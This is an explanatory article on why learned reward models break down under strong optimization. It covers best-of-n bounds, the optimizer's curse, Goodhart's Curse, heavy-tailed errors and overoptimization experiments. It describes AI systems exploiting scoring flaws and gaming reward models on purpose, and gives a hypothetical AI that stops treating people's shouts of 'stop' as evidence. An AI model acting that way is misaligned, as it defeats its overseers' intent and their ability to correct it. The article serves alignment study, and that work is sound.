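# Why a Nearly Right Objective Can Fail Under Optimization When Nearly Right World Knowledge Does Not

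## What is the claimed difference between knowing the world and learning what people value?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people actually have. Nobody has managed to write those aims down in full, so one branch of the field, value learning, works on getting machines to infer them from evidence, such as the choices people make or the answers they prefer. Nobody could write down everyday knowledge of the world in full either, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, eventually learned most of it from text. They still get things wrong, and people find them useful anyway. It seems natural to expect that learned values will also be good enough even if they are slightly wrong.

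Alignment researchers, including Rohin Shah and John Wentworth in a 2019 exchange, have discussed a reason to doubt that last step. A machine might learn what people value about as well as it learns facts, and the result could still be bad, because it uses the two differently. It consults its knowledge of facts, but it searches for whatever scores highest on its learned values, and a hard search tends to find the places where the scoring is wrong.

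### Common sense and its errors

Commonsense knowledge is background knowledge that people share but rarely state. Lenat (1995) gives examples in *CYC*: nobody eats while asleep; you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts; half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) count social relations, goals, emotions and norms as common sense, along with objects and events. Much of what we know about what people value, such as that they do not want their plates thrown away, is therefore already commonsense knowledge.

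In 1984, the computer scientist Lenat began entering such knowledge into a computer by hand, in a project called Cyc. By 1995, Cyc had taken a person-century of work and held about a million handwritten axioms. It never produced the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting, though it grew to some 30 million assertions and cost $200 million, according to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

Even this painstaking version was approximate. Lenat pointed out that his assertions hold only by default, and that some are false in an operating theatre, where a surgeon can see a patient's heart. Common sense can help even though it has exceptions.

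Language models acquire knowledge of the world as a by-product of learning to predict text. For a test called *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers wrote everyday questions in over 100 languages, many of them about local food and customs. One part offers two answers to each question, so guessing would score 50%, and the other offers four. Some of the commercial systems in the trial, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over 90% on both parts. The best system for each language scored at least 90% in all but about a dozen languages. But on the four-answer questions, no system scored above 33% in Ekpeye or 37% in Idoma, two languages of Nigeria.

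The remaining errors have a pattern. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 trick questions, including whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to go back. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% right overall, but the eight models averaged only 40% on questions with an unstated physical requirement like this one. Tang attributes these mistakes to the models following a rule that works in most similar-sounding cases, such as walking when the distance is short. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found that gpt-4o, an older model, repeated its errors across different wordings and languages, though its answers often changed when a substantially different prompt drew on the same information.

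Newer models do better on this kind of question. On SimpleBench, another collection of trick questions about everyday situations, nine people averaged 83.7%, and by September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6%, according to Tabbit's record of the leaderboard. None of these figures is a general measure of common sense. Gevers and Daelemans compared 23 freely downloadable models and found that scores on well-known commonsense tests consistently predicted performance on only a few of eight other tasks that should draw on the same knowledge. Still, if a model tells someone to return a car on foot, the person will probably notice the silly mistake, and the model remains worth having.

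### How comparisons become a score

Developers usually turn human preferences into something a machine can optimize by training a reward model on human or machine judgments to score outputs. The judgments are mostly comparisons. People struggle to say whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Comparisons are often more reliable evidence, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory.

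*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to train a reward model. Developers collect many pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, and a person marks the better answer in each pair. The developers then take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole model to give the preferred answer the higher number.

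The mathematics comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as a noisy sign of an underlying score. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scored the chosen answer two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if the model scored it two points lower.

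Only the difference between scores appears in the formula. Adding a hundred points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 8 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". The training also provides no direct evidence about answers unlike any in the collection. The reward model will still score them, but no person's choice supports the score. The usual check, in which developers hold back some of the pairs and count how often the reward model agrees with the human choice, has the same limit. Wen, Lou and colleagues note in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that it remains unclear how well this accuracy reflects the performance of the system that developers then train using the reward model.

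During that further training, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is now an objective, the quantity that a system's search or training is set up to maximize. It is also a proxy, a measurable or learned stand-in for what people want. According to Lambert, the two can differ because the reward model fits the raters' choices imperfectly, and because the choices raters make in a controlled setting may differ from what users will want later.

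### Three uses of a learned model

A learned model can answer questions, predict consequences within a plan, or score options so that a machine can choose the highest-scoring one. An error that hardly matters in one of these uses can be disastrous in another. If a household robot wrongly tells its owner that a cast-iron pan can go in the dishwasher, the harm is small. The owner wasn't searching for questions the robot would get wrong, so a robot that is right about 95% of the things people ask will give good answers 95% of the time, and an owner who doubts an answer can look it up.

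Later the owner asks for a clean kitchen by six o'clock. The robot now needs to predict how long the dishwasher will take and what state everything will be in when it stops. It does this with a world model, a learned model that predicts facts or the consequences of actions. The mistake about cast iron does damage directly here, because the robot puts the pan in the dishwasher and the pan rusts. In a longer plan, one false prediction can spoil every step that depends on it. But if the robot is only comparing a few ordinary ways of washing up, most of its predictions will hold, and the kitchen will be clean even though one pan has rusted.

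The robot still has no way to tell a good job from a bad one. Its makers therefore show people pairs of photographs of tidied kitchens, ask which looks better, and train a reward model on the answers. On ordinary kitchens, the picture it scores higher is the one people prefer 95% of the time. The robot then generates ten thousand plans, predicts how the kitchen will look after each, scores the predicted pictures with the reward model, and carries out the plan with the highest score. Nearly all the plans lead to kitchens like the ones in the photographs, but a few leave the kitchen bare because the robot throws out the plates with the rubbish. The comparisons included no bare kitchens, but people tended to prefer clear surfaces in the kitchens they saw. The reward model extends that pattern and gives the bare kitchen the highest score, so the robot throws out the plates.

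The robot's factual knowledge was accurate. Its world model correctly predicted that the kitchen would end up bare. If the owner had asked beforehand whether people mind losing their plates, the robot would have correctly answered that they do. But it did not use that knowledge when choosing its plan.

How likely this is depends on how hard the robot searches. The plans it would come up with before looking at any scores make up its base distribution, and optimization pressure is how far search or training moves its choices away from that distribution towards high scores. A robot that picks the better of two plans applies very little pressure and will probably never consider throwing out the plates. A robot that picks the best of ten thousand applies much more. According to Lambert, researchers measure this movement in language models with KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution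 has moved from another, and most developers in 2026 subtract a penalty for it during training. One reason to do so is that the proxy's score can keep rising after the real quality of the answers has started to fall, which researchers call overoptimization.

### The claim and its rivals

The first of the claim's two parts is a concession that values may be as learnable as facts. The claim does not depend on human values being mysterious or on machines being bad at understanding people. It could hold even for a robot that could pass any quiz about what its owner likes.

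The second part is that a learned objective must nevertheless meet a higher standard of accuracy. A model that answers questions needs roughly a low average error over the cases that come up, while an objective under a strong search needs something closer to a low uniform error, which is the largest error over all the cases the search can reach. The kitchen reward model had a low average error but a very high uniform error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a system with large regret, meaning that the system does much worse by the true objective than it could have done. This happens mainly because optimization shifts the system towards a different distribution of cases from the one in the data.

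This claim has two qualifications. First, Fluri and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, so a reward model could in principle meet the higher standard. Second, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which outputs become more probable during training and found that some wrong rewards are harmless or even helpful. For example, it would have done no harm if the kitchen reward model had mixed up two equally acceptable ways of stacking bowls. The dangerous errors are those that rate a bad option above the good ones when the search can reach that bad option.

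There are other possible explanations of the difference. It may depend on the role a model plays, in which case a world model would fail in the same way if a planner searched hard enough for plans that look good by its predictions. It may depend on feedback, because a rusty pan soon exposes a false belief about cast iron, while a false score may go uncorrected. Another suggestion is that facts and values generalize differently, so a system that agrees with people about every familiar kitchen could still disagree with them about an unfamiliar one. Others blame the agent's design, since a robot that settled for a decent plan, or kept close to the plans people normally make, would have left the plates alone. Finally, values may simply be harder to learn than facts, which is the view the claim is meant to deny.

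## Why does picking the highest score also pick out the scorer's errors?

Suppose the household robot's reward model has a single flaw. One in every hundred plans the robot comes up with is terrible, and the reward model scores every terrible plan above every sound one. Otherwise it ranks plans correctly. This reward model is excellent by the usual test, which compares random pairs of plans. It scores the wrong plan higher only when exactly one of the two is terrible, which happens about 2% of the time.

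The robot now draws n plans from its base distribution and carries out the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-n. It will do something terrible whenever at least one of the n plans is terrible. Each plan is sound with probability 0.99, so all n are sound with probability 0.99^n, and the robot does something terrible with probability 1 − 0.99^n.

| Plans drawn | Chance that the robot carries out a terrible plan |
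|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row. The first row is like asking a question and accepting the first answer. In the last row, the same 1% error rate makes disaster almost certain. Making the flaw rarer helps, but drawing more plans can cancel the improvement. To keep the chance of disaster at 1% while the robot draws 10,000 plans, its makers would have to cut the share of terrible, overrated plans to about one in a million.

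The example assumes that the errors fall where they do the most harm. If the reward model had given the terrible plans middling scores, its errors would have been as harmless as the mistakes that Shang and colleagues describe, provided the robot had also drawn a good plan.

### How far a search can multiply the average error

Best-of-n makes any plan at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw, which limits the damage. It can return a plan only if that plan appears among the n draws, and for a plan with probability p in a single draw, the chance of that is at most n × p.

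The average error is each plan's error multiplied by its probability, added up over all the plans. If no probability grows more than n-fold, the total can't either:

average error on the plans that best-of-n picks ≤ n × average error on ordinary plans

In the kitchen example the limit for ten plans is 10%, and the true figure is 9.6%, so the bound is sometimes almost exact.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this step to analyse language models that write several answers and return the one a reward model scores highest. They measure error as the share of random pairs on which the reward model and the true reward disagree. They also prove that no rule for choosing among sampled answers can remove the problem in general. For any such rule, there are cases where the reward model is nearly right on ordinary pairs but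 the system still loses about as much as a well-tuned best-of-n would.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures error by its square, which gives a different growth rate. Picking the best of n answers can multiply the mean squared error by n, and so the typical error by the square root of n. Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 and its typical error is 0.01. Picking the best of 100 answers can raise that to 0.1, and picking the best of 10,000 can raise it to 1, which is the whole scale. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-n does lose about this much.

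Drawing more answers also helps, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a really good one. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the shortfall from missing such an answer shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers drawn, while the possible loss from scoring errors grows with √n. The best n therefore depends on the scorer's accuracy. Ignoring a slowly changing factor, it is about four times as large when the reward model's errors are one-eighth the size. When Huang and colleagues tried best-of-n on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell.

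This fits with the guarantee from Fluri and colleagues that a low enough expected error leads to low regret. For best-of-n, "low enough" means small compared with 1/n. A low average error is a good safeguard against a search whose size is known and modest, but a stronger search requires a lower error.

### When the error is small everywhere

There is another kind of accuracy for which the size of the search makes no difference. John Wentworth has used a simple proof of this in discussions of value learning. Suppose a proxy is never wrong by more than some amount ε (epsilon) about any option at all. Call the truly best option A, and the option with the highest proxy score B. Then:

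- B is truly worth at least its score minus ε.
- B's score is at least as high as A's score, since B scored highest.
- A's score is at least A's true worth minus ε.

So B is worth at most 2ε less than A, however many options there are. If the reward model is always within half a point on a ten-point scale, the plan the robot picks will be at most one point worse than the best one it searched, whether it searched a hundred plans or a trillion.

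Two reward models can both have an average error of 0.1 points on that scale. An even model is wrong by 0.1 points about every plan. A patchy model is right about 99% of plans but gives 10 points to the remaining 1%, which are worth nothing. If the robot uses the even model, the plan it picks is at most 0.2 points worse than the best one available. If it uses the patchy model to choose from 300 plans, and sound plans all score below 10, it has a 95% chance of picking one that is worth nothing.

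Their uniform errors, 0.1 and 10, differ by a factor of 100, but a developer who looks only at the average error cannot tell the two models apart. Sampling doesn't reliably expose the difference either, because someone who checks the patchy model on 100 random plans has a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes.

So approximate values don't necessarily fail under optimization, and "slightly wrong" can mean two different things. Wentworth takes the 2ε bound to show that the problem comes from how a proxy generalizes, not from its being an approximation.

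### The optimizer's curse

The patchy model's errors are all overestimates. Picking the highest score can also mislead when a scorer is as likely to underrate an option as to overrate it. Its errors may average zero across all the options, but the option with the highest score will tend to be overrated.

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The optimizer's curse*, using the case of a business analyst who estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces their simplest example, in which three projects are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Because the projects have the same true value, the one with the highest estimate is the one with the highest error. The highest estimate is 0.85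 on average, so a client who picks that project expects an average of 0.85 and gets nothing.

If the projects differ in true value, the best one is more likely to get the highest score, and the disappointment shrinks. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. In 2007 they corrected a simulation error that had made the effect look too small. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. At three standard deviations it is 0.07, and the analyst picks the best project 98% of the time.

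Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, and they describe it as "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down what projects of this kind are usually worth and how much they vary. The analyst then moves each estimate towards the usual value, adjusting noisier estimates more. If the analyst starts with the same expectations for every project and all the estimates are equally noisy, this adjustment keeps the ranking the same and only corrects what the client expects to get. If some estimates are much noisier than others, the adjustment can change which project the client chooses.

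Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours the actions the agent is most unsure about. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, gives an example. Five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others would each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased, but the highest estimate among the bad actions will on average be about $96, and an agent that takes the highest estimate overall will choose a bad action about 90% of the time. An agent that knew how noisy each estimate was could avoid this by heavily discounting the noisiest ones.

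### Goodhart's Curse

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. Arbital gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. Line count had never been a very good measure of useful work, and paying by the line made it a worse one.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's Curse. Suppose people try to convey their true values V to a powerful AI, and the AI ends up with a slightly different score U. An AI that looks for very high values of U will tend to find places where U is higher than V. This happens even if the AI isn't hostile and knows nothing about V, because options where U is too high are unusually common among the high scores. The problem gets worse as AIs become more capable, because they can consider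 more options and find smaller and rarer flaws in U. Yudkowsky's argument also applies to an AI that adjusts gradually towards a higher score instead of comparing options one by one, because the errors in U affect the direction of each small step.

Designers could make the AI treat U as an uncertain estimate, as the Bayesian remedy does, and avoid options it is unsure about. This helps with errors in estimating the target, but not with an error in the target itself. Yudkowsky argues that people would still have to define what the AI is uncertain about, and they could get that definition wrong. In the article's example, the designers tell an AI that human values are whatever a certain procedure would read off from human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it stays cautious and treats people's objections as evidence. Later it scans a brain and becomes certain that the procedure's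 answer is to give people heroin. By its formal definition it has no doubts left, so it no longer treats shouts of "stop" as evidence.

Whether this argument is worrying depends on how large the overestimates are and where they occur. Yudkowsky admits in his article that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. He also mentions a simple case, credited to Scott Garrabrant, in which maximizing the wrong thing works rather well.

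### A case where selection does little harm

Suppose each option's true value follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer's error follows the same distribution, independently of the true value, and the score is the sum of the two. This is a very bad scorer, because half of the variation in its scores is noise.

The highest score among 1,000 options will be about 4.6 on average. Value and error follow the same distribution and are added together to give the score, so on average each contributes half of the winner's 4.6. The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3. A perfect scorer would have picked the option with the highest true value, which is about 3.2.

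The client expected 4.6 and will be very disappointed, but 2.3 is still much better than 0, the average value of an option picked at random. Searching more options continues to help. With a million options, the winning score is about 6.9 and the winner is worth about 3.4, while the best available option is worth about 4.9. However many options are searched, the noisy scorer's pick is worth about 71% of what a perfect scorer's would be.

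Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, sum up this case by calling the proxy "inefficient, but it's not doomed". The reason is that expected true value rises in a straight line with the score. If value and score are jointly normal with mean zero, then

expected true value at score u = u × (covariance of value and score) / (variance of score)

The fraction is fixed, at one half in the example, so if it's positive for ordinary options, it's also positive for the most extreme ones.

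*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that pushing up the score still pushes up the true value without limit even when value and error are correlated, as long as the true value varies more than the error does. Among the top-scoring options, the correlation between score and value fades to nothing. The score becomes nearly useless for telling these options apart, but they are all still excellent. The paper calls this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

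This is a real argument against assuming that any gap between a proxy and the truth must end in disaster. But it depends heavily on how quickly extreme values become rare in a bell curve.

### When large errors are not rare enough

In a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding a threshold falls by a larger factor with each standard deviation above the mean. According to Kwa and Thomas, fewer than 1% of draws that are at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. Suppose an option's value and the scorer's error are independent, each follows a standard normal distribution, and they add up to 6. A 3 and a 3 is then about 8,000 times as likely as a 0 and a 6. High scores therefore tend to come from options that are fairly good and whose scores are also raised by a fairly large error.

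Heavy-tailed distributions behave differently. Their extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. One example from Kwa and Thomas has a probability density proportional to e^(−√|x|). If value and error both follow that curve and add up to 100, a split of 0 and 100 is about 60 times as likely as a split of 50 and 50. Nearly all of a very high score therefore comes from either value or error. If error has the heavier tail, it will almost always be the source.

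Kwa and Thomas proved a theorem about this. Value and error are independent, the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense, and the tail of the true value is lighter by a sufficient margin. Then, as the score threshold t goes up,

expected value of options scoring at least t → expected value of all options

A little selection helps, but very strong selection brings the expected true value back to where it started. There is also a proof that if the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected options grows without limit as selection gets stronger.

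A simplified example shows the rise and fall. One scorer is exactly right about 999 options in every 1,000, but it adds an enormous random amount to the score of the remaining one, regardless of that option's true value. The table compares the average true value of this scorer's picks with that of the noisy bell-curve scorer's picks.

| Options searched | Best available | Picked with bell-curve errors | Picked with rare, enormous errors |
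|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With up to 100 options, the scorer with rare errors is clearly better, and anyone testing it on ordinary cases would think it nearly perfect. With 10,000 options, it is worthless, while the scorer that is always a bit wrong keeps finding better options. A good record under weak optimization may therefore be little help in deciding which scorer to trust under strong optimization.

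El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimated how selective one can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, they suggest narrowing the options to no less than the top half. At 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and narrowing to the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few measures of anything people care about come close to.

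Kwa and Thomas call the disappearance of the gain "catastrophic Goodhart", which makes it sound worse than it is. When errors are independent of true value, an option with a higher true value needs less luck to pass any given threshold, so selection either favours better options or makes no difference. The selected option is therefore no worse on average than a random one. Other researchers have proved that some proxies lead to catastrophe in the ordinary sense, which is a much worse outcome. A household robot with errors of this kind would search for better options and still do the washing-up no better than usual, but it would have no particular tendency to throw out the plates.

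### When the error depends on the value

The most serious objection to this mathematics is that a scorer's errors are rarely independent of the value of what it scores. The bare kitchen was bad because the plates were gone, and their absence also raised its score by leaving the surfaces clear.

Kwa and Thomas accept that independence is a strong assumption. They consider using an AI to write plans for alignment research and picking the plan that people rate highest. Complicated and ambitious plans are likely to have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to judge, so the largest rating errors will tend to be on the plans with the largest effects. The reverse may be true in some fields, since a formal mathematical proof can be both valuable and easy to check.

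Even light-tailed errors can make a search fail if they depend on the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a scorer for options whose true values follow a standard normal distribution. The scorer adds unbiased normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to middling options, those with values between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. It is more accurate than a scorer that adds the same noise to every option, but picking the highest score from a very large number of options gives a worse result with it. An option worth 5 or more comes up about once in 3.5 million draws, while a middling option reaches a score of 5 by luck thousands of times as often. Nearly all the top scores therefore belong to middling options, and the winner's true value levels off at no more than about 1. If the noise applied to every option, the winner's true value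 would keep rising as the number of options grew.

Picking the highest score can do more harm if the largest errors fall on the worst options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but extreme errors are most common where the true value is lowest. Maximizing the score then drives the expected true value down without limit. Checking the average and spread of the errors at each level would not reveal the problem.

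Majka and El-Mhamdi found something similar for a goal that cannot fall below zero. In their model, the error is heavy-tailed, and large errors tend to go with low values of the goal. As the score rises, the goal falls towards zero. In one version, doubling the score threshold cuts the expected value of the selected options to a quarter. The fall is faster when the error has the lighter of two heavy tails, the opposite of what we would expect if the error were independent of the goal. So which options the errors fall on matters at least as much as the shape of their distribution.

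There is some evidence that learned reward models have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, even very strong optimization should keep improving true quality. But in earlier experiments with other reward models, quality eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors depended on quality, though they allow that a better search might have found heavy tails. They also proved that a KL penalty does not by itself protect against heavy-tailed errors.

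### Sorting the cases

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal, and its names for them help keep these cases separate.

Regressional Goodhart happens because selecting for a high score also selects for noise. It includes the optimizer's curse and the examples in which error is independent of value, with light or heavy tails. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind of Goodhart to correct for, since Bayesian reasoning deals with it directly.

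In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches options so unlike the familiar ones that the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. The robot's bare kitchen is an example. In ordinary kitchens, clearer surfaces mean someone has put things away. Once everything is away, the only way to make a kitchen look emptier is to get rid of things the owner needs. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen because the learned rule was too simple, or because the world works differently at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change can be sudden. Discounting noisy estimates won't help much if the reward model gives a wrong score with high confidence to a kind of kitchen absent from its training data.

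Causal Goodhart arises when acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example about chatbots. Informative answers are often long because they contain more information, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Training a chatbot to score well on that reward model then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

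Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money. An AI system could similarly write answers deliberately to exploit its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do that, and warned that the patterns they measured might break down once models could. The n-fold bound would not hold for such a system, because it assumes that the options come from a distribution fixed before anyone looked at the scores. A system that already knew about a flaw could aim for it on the first attempt.

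## What happens when AI systems are optimized against learned reward models?

Mathematics can show that some scoring errors ruin a search while others do little harm, but it takes experiments to find out which kind real reward models have. In most experiments so far, optimizing a language model against a learned reward model improved its answers at first, but in many of them, further optimization made the answers worse.

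Training against an approximate reward model can greatly improve a model's answers at first. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in 2022, human raters preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a model over a hundred times larger without comparable training. The smaller model had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the larger had 175 billion.

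*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already reported the later decline. The researchers trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries, then optimized summarizers against it to different degrees. People compared the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The project's reward models were good by the usual test of how accurately they predict people's choices. One with 6.7 billion parameters was nearly as accurate as a single human, though the optimization experiment used an earlier version.

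### A model in place of the people

Measuring this rise and fall precisely would take a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with another reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the truth. Researchers call the scores from such a fixed model the gold reward.

The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. For the optimization, they used both best-of-n, with n as high as 60,000, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language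 model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, which had a gold score of −0.34. Results on single questions are noisy, but the averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

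### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by KL divergence. For best-of-n, they used a formula that depends only on the number of draws:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ten draws give 1.4 nats, 1,000 give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10.0. The curves are simplest when written in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
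- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Both formulas measure gold reward relative to the average answer before optimization. α (alpha) reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β (beta) reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce gold reward later. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

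A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / 2β

and its height is α²/4β. At twice that distance, the whole gain has disappeared and the chosen answers are no better than random ones. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which puts the peak at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

with a height of β times that distance. Here the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula breaks down very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite, but this doesn't affect the peak.

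Larger reward models had smaller values of β. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted reward models of every size, so the whole improvement came from β. A small change in β can shift the peak considerably because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at 1.4 when d = 2.7. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, quality peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, so more optimization is possible before quality falls.

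Gao and colleagues connect the two numbers to different kinds of Goodhart effect. They link the early gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart. Because independent, normally distributed noise can't make the gold reward fall, they think extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible for the β term. This is an interpretation of the curves, since the experiment did not separate the causes directly.

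The size of the language model mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimization. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

However, KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point for the same improvement, partly because a model can change in ways that affect neither score. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

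### How much does more data help?

More comparisons also gave better gold scores, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much better. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for a rule relating the number of comparisons to gold scores in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using newer and larger models.

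The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A single language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and these were paired off to give 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons, from two prompts, and the largest had all 300,000.

For the test, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They tried best-of-n at many values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy achieved. This peak gain is what a developer would get by knowing exactly how hard to optimize. If M is the number of comparisons, it closely followed

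peak gain = a + b√(log M)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A straight line in M accounted for only 57.1%, and one in √M for 80.3%.

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The whole gain doesn't rise by the same percentage, because the constant a in the formula doesn't change. If the formula continued to hold, raising b√(log M) by another 40% would take more than 60 billion comparisons.

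The slow growth is more certain than its exact form. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, with no statistically significant difference. For the two larger proxies, the square-root form fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise. The results also held with an idealized form of reinforcement learning in place of best-of-n, and with realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels, though the fits were then a little looser.

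Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The bound combines two separate limits:

- **Optimization.** A system that stays within K nats of its base distribution can't raise its average reward by more than σ√(2K), even if it knows every answer's true worth.
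- **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. Even someone who knew exactly how good those answers were could only pick the best of them, and the best of m draws from a bell curve is on average no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

A developer who optimizes too little wastes some of the data. Once K exceeds the data limit, more optimization can't raise the maximum gain and may lead the system to exploit errors. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n, so the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to n for extra draws to stay useful. This is consistent with the earlier result that a reward model's average error must be small compared with 1/n.

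In the simplified model, a comparison between two answers gives no information about any third answer. This is an important omission, because real reward models generalize, and the experiment tested them on prompts they had never seen. The gold rewards also didn't quite follow a bell curve on the four prompts the researchers checked. The good fit is therefore mainly an empirical finding, and it hasn't yet been tested on human preferences.

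### Training without a separate reward model

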